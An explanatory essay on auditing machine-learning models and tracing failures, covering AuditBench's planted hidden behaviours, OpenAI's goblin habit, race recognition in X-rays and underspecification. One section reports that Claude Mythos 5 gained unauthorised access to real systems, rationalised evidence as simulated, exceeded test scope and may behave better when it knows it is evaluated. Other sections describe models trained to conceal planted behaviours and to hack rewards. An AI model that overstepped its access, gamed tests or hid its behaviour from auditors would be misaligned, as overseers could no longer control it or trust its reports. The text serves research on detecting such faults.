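Auditors with access to one layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than those with 3,000 transcripts and no layer access, and further layers added almost nothing. A company might therefore reasonably give auditors one layer and withhold the rest. The results varied between models, though, and the auditors had learned from models instructed to lie. On other kinds of lies, their average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

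Auditors therefore have a strong case for deeper access when they suspect deception or want to know how training produced a behaviour. The case is weaker for a regulator who wants to compare approval rates and may do better to ask for more queries. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for larger systems.

### An audit with an unknown property

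Unlike the regulator who suspects a lender of basing decisions on where applicants live, someone auditing a language model often doesn't know what to test, because the model's worst behaviour may be something nobody has thought of. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tested which tools help in this situation.

They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One version flatters every user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other people normally. Half the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained every copy not to confess its behaviour, using one of two methods. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and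 training against confession.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
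| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues a plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the target must begin its answer with given words, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

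The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the target's inputs and outputs. They work by getting the model out of its usual role. For example, when the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers was asked to write a user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, whereas it rarely did so without the tool. Although these tools are black-box, they need more control over the model than many chat services give ordinary customers.

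Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity helped on some models. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training they made the agent slightly worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the result, and they give three reasons:

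- The agent often ignored its tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it.
- Some tools led it astray. When steered towards honesty, the target confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated them.
- The agent missed the point of good evidence. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent just asked general questions about code and puzzles.

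These failings are partly the agent's, so a better agent might get more from the internal tools. The scoring is also generous, because an agent that gets one guess right out of ten has only found a lead, and someone still has to test all ten to find out which is right.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer tool, a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They gave known behaviours to many copies of one model, then trained a single add-on to make each copy report its own. With this tool, the agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench investigations, against 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best one that reads internal activity. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best black-box tool. The add-on requires the model's weights, so its success supports the case for deeper access.

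### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they know what an audit should find, which they don't know when a fault arises naturally. But a model trained for a few hours to flatter people may differ from one that learned to flatter people during ordinary training.

Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a natural behaviour may be more spread out. To test this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small models using seven training methods. When they mixed the unwanted behaviour into a more realistic training process, it was often harder to detect with interpretability tools than after the usual methods. Results also varied widely with the behaviour, the type of model and how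 the researchers generated the training data.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, showed that planting often damages the model in other ways. One released set of models scored only 86% as well as the original in conversation, and some could no longer explain their decisions because they had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". This damage may also affect audit tools such as the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into likely words. In 19 models from the suite by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability. The link was fairly strong for general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Tests on damaged models may therefore underestimate how well the tool works.

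Some models may rarely show the behaviours planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 models from AuditBench's smaller set, which is based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Seven passed. AuditBench's main results come from the larger Llama models, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that all of those show their behaviour more than the original Llama does. Still, if a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an agent's failure to find it is little evidence that the agent is bad at auditing.

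Shenoy and colleagues tested this more directly in their work on introspection adapters. For two AuditBench behaviours, they compared models that acquired the behaviour after the adapter was trained with models that had it from the start. The second case is closer to a natural fault, which is already in the model when the auditor begins. Models in the first group reported the behaviour at a rate of 22–26%, compared with 8–10% in the second group and 0% without the adapter. Another model had been trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, it reported 16 of its 52 separate habits but never the aim behind them.

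Karvonen and colleagues' experiment on Gemma's mistakes came closest to a test on natural behaviour, and none of the three internal tools helped. The predictors already knew what the model had done and had to judge a proposed cause. Looking for a behaviour that nobody has noticed is a different problem, and a list of active features might help an auditor with that even if it doesn't identify the cause.

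## Failures that were traced and failures that were not

A successful audit may show only that a model does something wrong, and its developers still have to find out why. A failure is unexplained if nobody has identified its root cause, which is the feature, computation, data or training step that, if changed, would have prevented the failure. People often find only part of the cause.

### What it takes to explain a failure

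Suppose the lender uses model B (score = 2 × income − debt − area − 3) and refuses someone with income 3, debt 1 and area index 3, who scores −1. A full explanation has to answer three questions:

- Which feature drove the output? Area did, because the same person would have scored 1 in an area with index 1.
- Which computation used that feature? The formula subtracts the area index from the score.
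- Which part of training taught the model to do this? Perhaps it was the loan officers' old refusals in the training records.

Someone who knows what in the input caused an error can usually work out how a formula produced it, but may not be able to do so for a deep network. Karvonen and colleagues found that the parameter names "max" and "min" led Gemma to misdescribe a function, but did not find which units connected the names to the mistake. Similarly, someone who makes an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a model, knows which change caused the error but may not know why the network responds to it. Explaining why training produced a particular model can be hard even when the model is simple, partly because several models can fit the same records equally well, a problem known as underspecification.

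The lender could delete area from the formula once it had answered the first question. But if it retrained the model on the same records, the algorithm might penalise a related feature instead, such as the branch where people apply. To prevent that, the lender would need to know about the records.

People can predict a failure without being able to explain it. An engineer may correctly predict from testing that a network will misread 2% of scanned forms each month, without knowing why it misreads any of them. A failure that surprises everyone may also turn out to have an obvious cause, such as two swapped columns in a data file. A repair doesn't require an explanation either. The lender could go back to last year's model without finding out what was wrong with this year's, or it could know the cause and leave the problem unfixed because retraining is expensive.

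### Most reported failures have ordinary causes

Many failures in running a language model have nothing to do with what the network learned. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 705 failures that users of the open model families DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen reported on GitHub before late April 2025. These users were running the models on their own computers or training them further. Two researchers independently assigned a cause to each failure.

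| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as incompatible software or too little memory | 320 | 45% |
| The user's settings or code | 181 | 26% |
| Bugs in the model's software | 101 | 14% |
| Damaged files or problems with low-precision numbers | 83 | 12% |
| Unknown | 20 | 3% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the count for users' settings and code is 179, which makes no real difference. Most of the failures (431) were crashes. In another 239, the model ran but produced faulty output, such as gibberish or endless repetition, and the researchers found a cause for all of these. For example, 41 came from bugs in the code that converts text into the units a model reads and back again. The 20 failures with unknown causes were all crashes or freezes, typically ones where the user had posted too little information to diagnose the problem.

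Someone whose model starts producing gibberish should therefore check the settings and software versions before suspecting the network. But we can't tell from the study how often a fault that a model has learned stays unexplained. People post on GitHub mainly when software breaks, and Yu and colleagues left out failures during the developers' original training. None of their categories covers learned faults. A model that gave slightly worse advice to some users would probably not have been in the sample.

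### Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

OpenAI traced one learned fault most of the way back to its source. *Where the goblins came from*, which it published in April 2026, explains why its models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, and a word can become much more frequent in percentage terms and still be rare.

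The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again:

1. It looked at where the word occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, then, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.
2. It looked for something in training that favoured the word. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.
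3. It asked why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality, since the reward applied only with it. Over the course of training, mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.
4. It searched the example conversations used to train GPT-5.5 and found many goblins and gremlins there, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the frogs were legitimate.

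OpenAI concluded that there was a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, developers reused some of those outputs as training examples, and the next round of training made the words even more common.

This is good evidence about which part of training taught the habit. It also identifies an input, the Nerdy instructions, that made mentions of goblins much more likely. OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs and rewards, with help from Codex, its coding agent. It did not need to know what computation leads the network to choose the word, and it does not describe that computation.

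That approach worked partly because a computer can count mentions of goblins. A habit of giving worse advice to people who sound unsure of themselves would be much harder to search for. It also helped that OpenAI had the rewards and the training data. An outside auditor could have found the link with the Nerdy personality by trying each setting, but could not have found the reward.

The most direct test would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins, but OpenAI does not report doing this. It both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if a later model mentions goblins less often, it will be hard to tell how much each change contributed.

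OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found out why its models mentioned goblins so often. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality, and employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to discourage the habit. This didn't really repair the fault, even though OpenAI could explain it, because an instruction doesn't remove what the model has learned.

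### Recognising race from X-rays

Researchers have made less progress in explaining how image models recognise a patient's race. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally cannot do from an X-ray. On the kind of ranking score Karvonen and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5, the networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also did well on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

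This ability is unexplained, but it isn't itself a failure. It can cause one if a diagnostic model relies on race, or on something correlated with it, and so misses more disease in one group. A radiologist checking the model's diagnoses would be unlikely to notice, because she can't see race in the image and typically has no record of it.

Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations. In the first four rows of this table, they tried to predict race from the suspected cause alone, so a low score counts against that explanation. In the last row, they removed the suspected cause from the image, so a high score counts against the explanation.

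| Suspected cause | Score |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 at most |
| The patient's diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Breast density and age, for mammograms | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |
| Bone density, removed by clipping the brightest parts of the image | about 0.95 |

Gichoya and colleagues could not find the information about race in any one part of the image either. A network given only a ninth of the image usually did almost as well as one given all of it. Covering the regions that heat maps marked as important lowered the score, but never below 0.67. Networks could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The team concluded that it was "unable to isolate specific image features" responsible for the ability.

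These tests rule out less than they may seem to, because a network might combine many clues that each predict race poorly alone. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible. Their network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which may support this, though balancing the data may also have left it fewer images to learn from.

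Later researchers have found some of the clues. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted the pixels of each shade of grey in each image and discarded everything else, including the anatomy. Their best model still predicted race from these counts with a score of 0.77. The shades depend partly on how a technician takes the image, so the researchers also restricted the data to one scanner model, one voltage and a narrow range of exposures. Networks given the full images scored 0.99 with or without these restrictions.

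Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links AI's ability to recognize race to how hospitals take the images, and reports that correcting for this reduces bias in diagnosis. According to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), one major contributor is view position, meaning whether the beam enters through the patient's front or back. Technicians often use the front for patients who are too ill to stand. If they do this more often for one racial group, a network can learn the difference without learning anything about anatomy.

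*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and concludes that non-biological factors largely drive the prediction of race. That may be right, but nobody has listed the factors and shown that networks can't predict race without them. The score of 0.99 with scanner model, voltage and exposure controlled suggests that much is still unexplained.

### Whether diagnostic models use what they can recognise

In *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity. The new layer scored 0.86. As with the probes of untrained networks, this shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to diagnose disease.

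Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test and got only 0.64. They took precautions that earlier researchers had recommended, such as using only frontal images and one image per patient, which may explain some of the difference. They also cite work in which diagnostic networks contained about as much information on race as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose added little of that information.

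The evidence on errors is also mixed. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021) examined underdiagnosis, or wrongly declaring a patient healthy. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary of the research, standard models systematically underdiagnosed Black patients, but such disparities tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and the distribution of diseases.

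Another team, led by researchers at MIT, found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between demographic groups (Trafton, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*). This suggests that the models use demographic shortcuts, but the finding is a correlation, and something else about the images could have produced both. The team shrank the gaps by retraining the models, but some of the retrained models had large gaps again when tested on patients from other hospitals.

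Part of the problem may lie in the last step of the calculation, when the model compares a patient's score with a threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers 117 chest X-ray models, traces the differences to the use of the same threshold for all groups. If the threshold is 0.5 and ill patients in one group tend to score slightly lower than ill patients in another, the model will miss more illness in the first group, even when it ranks the patients within each group equally well. This would explain where the unequal errors arise, but not why the scores are lower.

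Sutariya and Petersen also tried cropping each image to a box around the lungs, a repair that doesn't depend on knowing the clue. On images from a different hospital, the score for predicting race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the score for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. On images from the original hospital, cropping did not reduce the score for race. The average gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups narrowed slightly at the other hospital and widened slightly at the original one. Cropping is easy enough to be worth trying, but a hospital would still have to compare error rates between its own patient groups.

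### The search for the cause of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning

Anthropic failed to find a root cause for one serious fault, even though it had its own model and all the training records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. They happened during cybersecurity tests whose instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

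Anthropic was most concerned about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, especially what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Mythos 5 kept describing signs of the real internet as parts of a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements more or less at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said.

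Several experiments helped to show which parts of the input affected the behaviour. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the session, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps. Stronger hints that they were real changed what the model said but not what it did, and it abandoned its original plan only when told so unambiguously. A reminder of the rules stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. The model's own recent activity therefore seems to have led it to continue.

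Anthropic learned less about the model's computation. Natural-language autoencoders and another tool for reading internal activity suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic calls this evidence weak and warns that the autoencoders can produce false descriptions.

The investigators first looked for a cause in training by checking whether reinforcement learning had rewarded biased reasoning. They used a language model to flag milder forms of it in training episodes, such as breaking a rule because "the tests won't check this". The rate for Mythos 5 fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training, so they concluded that training did not directly encourage the behaviour. But the rate could have risen in a small group of tasks even as the overall rate fell, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely these mild cases relate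 to the severe one.

They also found training tasks in which the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or application was simulated. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may tend to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This is plausible, but such episodes made up only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and became less common during training.

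The most informative comparison involved some training tasks that Anthropic had left out. These tasks are impossible to complete legitimately, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. Employees found the second version more usable, its safety results were only slightly worse, and the company released it. Later, the investigators went back to a copy of the model from partway through training and continued with a wider range of such tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best:

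| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copy from partway through training | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Same copy, continued with more of these tasks | 2.8 |

Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The experiment shows that the tasks reduce biased reasoning, but not where that reasoning came from, because the copy already had a worse score before the two versions diverged.

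Biased reasoning, at least as Anthropic scores it, also can't fully explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models. Several older Claude models had worse average scores, between about 4.5 and 5.9. Yet in a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while none of the older models tested did so in more than 39%. Either the score doesn't measure what was unusual about Mythos 5, or something else, such as recklessness or greater ability, caused the difference.

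A related behaviour is trying to get out of a restricted test environment. Anthropic suspects that the main cause is reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. It had deliberately trained a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, that copy carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, never did. So training a model to cheat can produce this kind of behaviour, but the result doesn't establish that it did so in Mythos 5.

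Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its newer models do better in the simulated version, where Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents independently, which matters because the company has mostly judged its own model so far.

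It isn't clear how much of the improvement is real. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a separate case in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, good test results are weak evidence of how the models will behave elsewhere. If developers knew the root cause, they could check whether they had removed it, which would help settle the question.

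## Why the cause of a failure can stay hidden

Several obstacles can stop an investigation like Anthropic's search for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and a single failure may involve more than one of them.

### Equally good models that fail differently

Suppose all of the lender's past borrowers lived in areas with index 1, and the lender trains a model of this form:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × area + c

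Because area is always 1 in the records, w₃ and c have the same effect on every score. Training therefore moves them by the same amount at each step, so the gap between them never changes. The records determine only their sum, which is −4. If training starts with c = −2 and w₃ = 2, it ends with c = −4 and w₃ = 0, which is model A. If it starts with c = −1 and w₃ = 1, it ends with c = −3 and w₃ = −1, which is model B. The starting values come from a random number generator, whose setting engineers call the seed. Whether the lender penalises people from other areas therefore depends on the seed, and no test on applicants from area 1 can reveal which model the lender has.

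*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source. The paper separates this from a more familiar problem, in which a model can do well on the training data by relying on the wrong feature. For example, one model learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they thought were cancerous. Any copy trained on those images would probably do the same, whereas with underspecification, one copy may fail where another does not.

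D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

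D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence from ten models for skin conditions was weaker. Their accuracy varied more than expected for one skin type, but D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

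The useful explanation for these failures is that the lender's records contained nobody from other areas. Changing the seed would have prevented some of the failures, so by a literal reading the seed is the root cause, but the lender can't use that explanation. An investigator with only one trained copy of the model may not think to check whether the records leave anyone out.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) later measured how this affects individual patients in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 copies of each of several networks on five kinds of medical image, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. The copies disagreed on the diagnosis in 1.2% of cases for one combination of network and images, and in 50% for another, which used breast ultrasound. None of the test images came from a new camera or hospital.

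Nearly all the copies were statistically indistinguishable from the best copy of the same model, partly because the tests were limited. Accuracy differed by up to 16 points among the copies of one ultrasound network, and only a small test set could leave so large a gap statistically unresolved. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if two copies of one model can differ significantly, a significant difference that researchers find between two models may also come from the random seed.

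Larger language models may differ less from one training run to another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of copies trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. But models that behave alike can still work differently inside. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of one small language model learned to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words at a similar pace, yet the attention heads most responsible were in different layers. An engineer who finds the cause of a failure in one copy may therefore have to search again in another.

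### Causes that mask one another

Researchers usually test whether part of a network matters by removing it and seeing what changes. The test fails if another part can do the same job, as with the two units that could each approve a loan. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it.

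Mueller distinguishes this from a case in which Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and Billy's would have hit it a moment later. Researchers had already found this second kind of redundancy in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown the first kind in a large language model, where the effects of similar parts usually add up, so removing either one does some damage.

Backup components can hide which parts of a model normally produce an answer. When GPT-2 completes "Ben passed the salt to", three attention heads write the correct name, "Anna". The model's margin in favour of that name is normally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, according to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), because eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Removing the backups along with the three main heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate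 effects would suggest.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads already removed. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead started by removing three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The method therefore requires knowing the main heads already. Even in GPT-2, a tiny model with 144 heads, someone who didn't know them would have 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples to try.

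The backups may have been opposing the removed part all along, rather than waiting to be switched on, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Suppose one unit adds 3 to a loan score, and a second always subtracts a third of whatever the first adds. Deleting the first unit removes 3 points but also ends a deduction of 1, so the score falls by only 2. The second unit seems to have compensated for the loss, although it is following the same rule as before.

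To test this, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They used four language models that classified statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. If backups switch on when something breaks, their contribution should stay flat and then jump as the signal weakens. Instead, the contribution of 68 of 81 units changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those units worked against the main neurons. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way.

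This is encouraging for investigators because a part that is always active leaves traces in the intact model. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup, by contrast, can look exactly like an irrelevant part. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied units that write words related to truth and falsity, so other kinds of unit may behave differently. On either account, if deleting a part changes little, that is poor evidence that the part did nothing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this but treats the difficulty as a practical one, since researchers can run a model on the same input as often as they like.

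### The cost of retraining

The most direct way to test a suspected cause in the training data is to remove it and train again. The lender could delete the loan officers' old refusals and see whether the penalty on area disappears. Retraining would take seconds for a model with four weights, but it takes weeks or months in a large data centre for a leading language model. This is presumably one reason OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward it blamed for the goblins.

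Underspecification makes this test require even more training runs. If a failure appears with only half of all seeds, it will be missing from a single retrained model half the time, even if the deleted records had nothing to do with it. Testing five suspected causes with ten seeds each, plus ten for the original data, would take 60 training runs. D'Amour and colleagues could compare 100 versions of the language model BERT partly because they trained only five from the beginning, then made 20 versions of each by varying a short final stage of training. The versions scored similarly at judging how alike two sentences are, but varied widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs.

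Investigators can save money by restarting from a copy of the model saved partway through training, as Anthropic did, or by using a smaller model. Restarting from a saved copy doesn't let them test anything that happened before the copy was saved, and a smaller model may not have the fault.

### Features without a name

An investigator may also find the feature responsible for a failure but be unable to say what it represents. Mueller notes that methods which need no prior guess about how a model works often identify parts that nobody can interpret. Methods that find interpretable parts tend to need more computation or an initial guess. Some of the clues that let networks recognise race in X-rays may also be impossible for people to interpret.

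Adversarial examples are the best-studied case. In a famous one, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person sees no difference, and a network became 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon. Their 2014 paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explains this by how small changes add up. If a model is a weighted sum and someone moves every feature by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, then

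change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For model A with ε = 0.01, the change is 0.01 × (2 + 1) = 0.03, which would rarely matter. For an image with 10,000 pixel values and weights that average 0.05 in size, the change is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 5. A deep network's units are simple enough that it behaves much like a weighted sum over short distances. Evidence for this explanation, called the local-linearity account, is that a single step calculated from the gradient is often enough to fool a network.

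The account doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the right label, and that networks learn them because training rewards anything that helps predict the label. An attacker changes those patterns and leaves the visible ones alone.

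Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and alter it imperceptibly until a trained network classifies it as a cat.
2. Label the altered photograph "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set with randomly chosen classes.
3. Train a new network on these photographs alone. To a person, nearly all of the labels are wrong.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

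The new network got about 63% right on a standard set with ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. It could have learned what cats look like only from the invisible alterations, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats.

Nakkiran replied the same year, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, with adversarial examples made by a different method. They fooled the original network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns, while others seem to exploit quirks of one network.

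The two main accounts are compatible. One describes how tiny changes can add up to a large effect, and the other describes what some of those changes contain. There is no agreed estimate of how many adversarial examples each explains, and an engineer can't use either to identify which pattern made the network label this panda a gibbon. Engineers can make networks harder to fool without resolving these questions, by training them on altered images, though this usually makes the networks somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

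### Looking for a fault that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation tools can reveal that a model relies on something its developers never thought of. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a spurious feature to the training images for one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

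To confirm that a network had learned to use the feature, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the network switched to the planted class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every feature and class. They then tried three kinds of explanation:

- Four heat-map methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients.
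- TCAV, which measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on an output. Because these can be inaccurate for deep networks, the researchers calculated them on a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

When the user knew what to look for, the tools often worked. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty networks' heat maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them. Both methods failed to detect the blur, for which heat-map similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. Heat maps also gave false alarms by partly highlighting the tag even for sound networks that ignored it (0.46 to 0.61).

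A user who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only images without one. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of faulty and sound networks on clean hand X-rays. The maps differed for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer has no sound network to compare with, and nothing in the faulty network's map of a clean image points to a missing tag. Two sound networks with different seeds might also produce different maps. TCAV had a similar limit. When the researchers tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound networks.

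They also asked 200 people to act as testers of the dog-breed model and say whether they would recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were warned about possible spurious features and others were not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
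|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who were warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools are ineffective against unknown spurious features. That seems slightly too strong, since unwarned people who saw heat maps or TCAV results rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, so they had some doubts, but not enough to keep it out of use.

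*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same situation and offers more hope that some explanation methods can detect unknown spurious features. Nobody seems to have repeated the user study in 2025 or 2026, so it is hard to say whether newer tools would do better.

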